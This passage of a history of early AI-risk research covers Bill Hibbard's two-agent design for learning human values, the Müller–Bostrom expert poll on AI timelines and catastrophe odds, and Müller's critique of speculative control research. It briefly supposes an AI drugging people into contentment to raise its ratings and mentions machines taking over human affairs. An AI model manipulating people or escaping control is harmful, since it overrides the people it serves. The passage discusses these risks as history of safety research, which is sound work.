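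The Singularity Institute gave its prize to Bill Hibbard, one of its most persistent critics, who had earlier argued with Yudkowsky about happiness-seeking machines and government regulation. Hibbard was already in contact with the Institute. His paper thanks its director, Luke Muehlhauser, for helpful discussions, and the Institute made him a research associate that month.

Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* proposed using two agents to solve a circular problem. People cannot accurately write down their own values, so a machine has to learn them. Learning them takes a powerful AI, but a powerful AI is safe only if it has already learned them.

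The first agent only learns. It looks for the computer program that best explains everything it has observed, including how each person behaves and what each person values:

Best model = the program *q* with the highest value of P(history | *q*) × 4^(−length of *q* in bits)

The second factor favours simple explanations. A program three bits longer than another gets a weight 4³ = 64 times smaller, so the agent chooses it only if it makes the observed history more than 64 times as likely. Hibbard proved that this agent would report its model accurately and do nothing else. The history is already over when the agent starts calculating, so the agent cannot improve its score by changing the world, and it makes no predictions about what people will do with the report.

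The second agent acts. It uses its model of each living person to rate a possible future between 0 and 1, adjusts the ratings so that helping unhappy people counts for more, and averages the results. If the adjustment is a square root, raising one person's rating from 0.04 to 0.16 adds 0.2 to their adjusted rating, while raising another's from 0.64 to 0.81 adds only 0.1, although the second increase is larger before the adjustment.

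Most importantly, Hibbard's agent counts only the ratings of people who already exist, as they were before it changed them. Suppose it could give everybody a drug that made them content with anything. After taking the drug, people would rate their lives at 1, but beforehand they might rate that future at 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by altering them. Counting only existing people also removes any reason to create new ones who are easy to please.

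Hibbard acknowledged that he could not prove the second agent would avoid all unintended behaviour. Because people's values change, he wanted the agent to relearn them regularly, but he admitted that this might bring new risks. He argued that the agent would never cause human extinction, because every sane person rates extinction near the bottom of the scale. That follows only if the model of people's values is accurate.

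The first stage has a less obvious weakness. The learning agent must not act, but it can only observe people if something else talks to them. Hibbard assigned this job to "many safe, human-level surrogate AI agents", but knowing how to build those would already solve a good part of the problem.

Hibbard thought the greater danger was that people would use advanced AI as a weapon in military and economic competition. A machine designed to beat somebody would have hostile goals because its owners wanted it to, and making it better at learning human values would not help the losers. *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* (Hobson, 2012), his university's report of the prize, quotes him comparing his work to the study of climate change. He expected IBM, Google, the American defence research agency DARPA or some other rich organisation to build AI, and saw himself as studying the side effects.

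Hibbard expanded the paper in his online book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), but the paper had little influence. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), he wrote that it had enjoyed its "moment of glory" and had "since been largely forgotten". He was pleased to find similar ideas in *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also wanted machines that start out uncertain about human preferences and learn them by observing people. Hibbard thought a weakness of his own paper was that it had ignored existing research on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour.

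### The poll

About ten days after the conferences, Müller and Bostrom emailed the participants a short questionnaire. They also sent it to three other groups, so AGI researchers could be compared with other experts on the same questions for the first time. They reported 170 responses from about 550 people in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. In the table, the dates and the chance of a fast takeoff are medians, and the figures for bad outcomes are averages.

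| Group | Responses | Even odds of high-level AI by | 90% chance by | Chance of superintelligence within two years after that | Chance of an existential catastrophe | Chance of any bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 24% | 36% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 18% | 35% |
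| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 6% | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 8% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 18% | 31% |

The AGI participants expected high-level AI soonest and were the most worried about it. They gave an existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited authors did. They were also hopeful, giving an average probability of 28% to an extremely good outcome and 25% to a fairly good one. Someone with these views would have counted as an optimist in the true-or-false survey in Mountain View.

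The participants could have disagreed widely and still averaged 24%. For example, the average would be the same if 54 of the 72 had answered 8% and the other 18 had answered 72%. So a typical AGI researcher may not have seen a one in four chance of catastrophe.

The participants had also just spent two afternoons hearing about risk, and the organisers themselves were surveying them. Seven of the 111 had come only for AGI-Impacts. Even if all seven had replied and put the chance of catastrophe at 100%, the other 65 respondents would have averaged about 16%, twice the figure for the most-cited authors. But those 65 may include staff of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute who attended both meetings. Nobody had asked the same people before the talks, so it is unclear whether the conference raised their estimates.

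The number of participants is uncertain. Müller writes in his editorial that about 150 people attended the main meeting, but the poll counts 111 for both events. If 150 is right and the poll's count left some of them out, the response rate was nearer 48%.

People who thought the subject foolish may have been less willing to answer the questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI who had spoken at the 2011 conference, refused, calling it biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents from two of the groups to answer, and three did. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected AI later than respondents did, but the sample was too small to settle the question.

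The combined estimate of a 31% chance of a bad outcome also needs caution because AGI participants gave 42% of the responses but made up a tiny part of the AI profession. The most-cited authors, who are a better guide to mainstream opinion, put the chance at 21%, including 8% for an existential catastrophe. That was still a striking estimate from senior researchers in a field that rarely discussed the subject, though only 29 of them replied.

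The worry also predated the Summits. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie, a founder of British AI research, reported in 1973. Of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

### A discredited word

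No paper in Müller's volume used "singularity" for the future development of AI, and only one submission had it in the title or subtitle. Müller concluded that the word was "now pretty much discredited in academic circles", except for David Chalmers's paper and the debate that followed it. He associated the word with conviction and fervour, transhumanism, and predictions like Kurzweil's that ignored the difficulties and risks. He thought it was becoming the trademark of an ideology.

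Some of Müller's evidence is weak. The call for papers used the terms "superintelligent machines" and "AGI", and authors tend to use the language of the call they are answering. He also mentioned that the Singularity Institute had changed its name, but it did so as part of selling the Summit. An academic publisher had just brought out a large collection called *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Müller himself cited, though only to complain about the vitriol in it. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, written years later, still has a section on superintelligence and the "singularity", which he puts in quotation marks.

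He was right about the direction, though. The Summits had made "singularity" famous by associating it with Kurzweil's curves and the promise of immortality, so a philosopher who wanted colleagues to take AI risk seriously had good reason to avoid the word. The argument needed only Good's intelligence explosion and a claim about goals, so it could be made just as well under another name.

### "Theological speculation"

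Müller was almost as hard on his own side, whose work he feared could look "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy". Researchers were trying to control something without knowing what form it would take, when it would arrive or how fast it would develop. Most of them assumed that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals, rather like a person. Müller pointed out that it might have no goals or individual identity, and that it might be so much more intelligent than people that they could never understand it, however much they knew about it.

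This worry remains even when the arguments are mathematical. Hibbard's proof is precise, but it is about an agent that nobody could build. Theologians have also reasoned carefully about beings they could not observe, and Kornai illustrated his method with Thomas Aquinas's claim that even God cannot create a mountain without a valley.

Müller defended the attempt by arguing that the stakes justified it. Nobody would board a plane with a 3% chance of crashing, he wrote, so a 3% chance of human extinction is reason enough for research. The comparison supports looking into the danger but is less helpful in deciding what to do next, because engineers can examine a plane and reduce its risk, whereas in 2012 there was no AGI to examine. Müller concluded that cautious progress was better than nothing.

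### The journal and the book

The *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* published nine of the 13 papers and keynotes in a special issue in 2014, a year later than planned. Researchers outside the AGI community could now cite a refereed collection on the risks of AI from an established AI journal. The Summits could not offer this, and the AGI proceedings did so only partly.

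Müller later edited a book that grew out of the issue, and called AGI-Impacts the "first conference on risks of AI". The workshops in Memphis, Arlington and Mountain View had discussed some of the same topics, but none had been a separate conference with its own call for papers. According to the book's publisher, CRC Press, it added a chapter by Daniel Dewey on how to deal with a fast takeoff and one by Mark Bishop, who saw no need to worry because he thought computers would remain in a state of "artificial stupidity".

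Müller's editorial also directed readers to Bostrom's forthcoming *Superintelligence*, which appeared in 2014 and reached far more people than the journal. The conference contributed a little to the book. Bostrom had spoken to the AGI researchers about the control problem, which became a central subject of the book, and he reported the poll's results in its first chapter. But the book was already under way, since the poll's email invitations said that Bostrom would use the answers in it.
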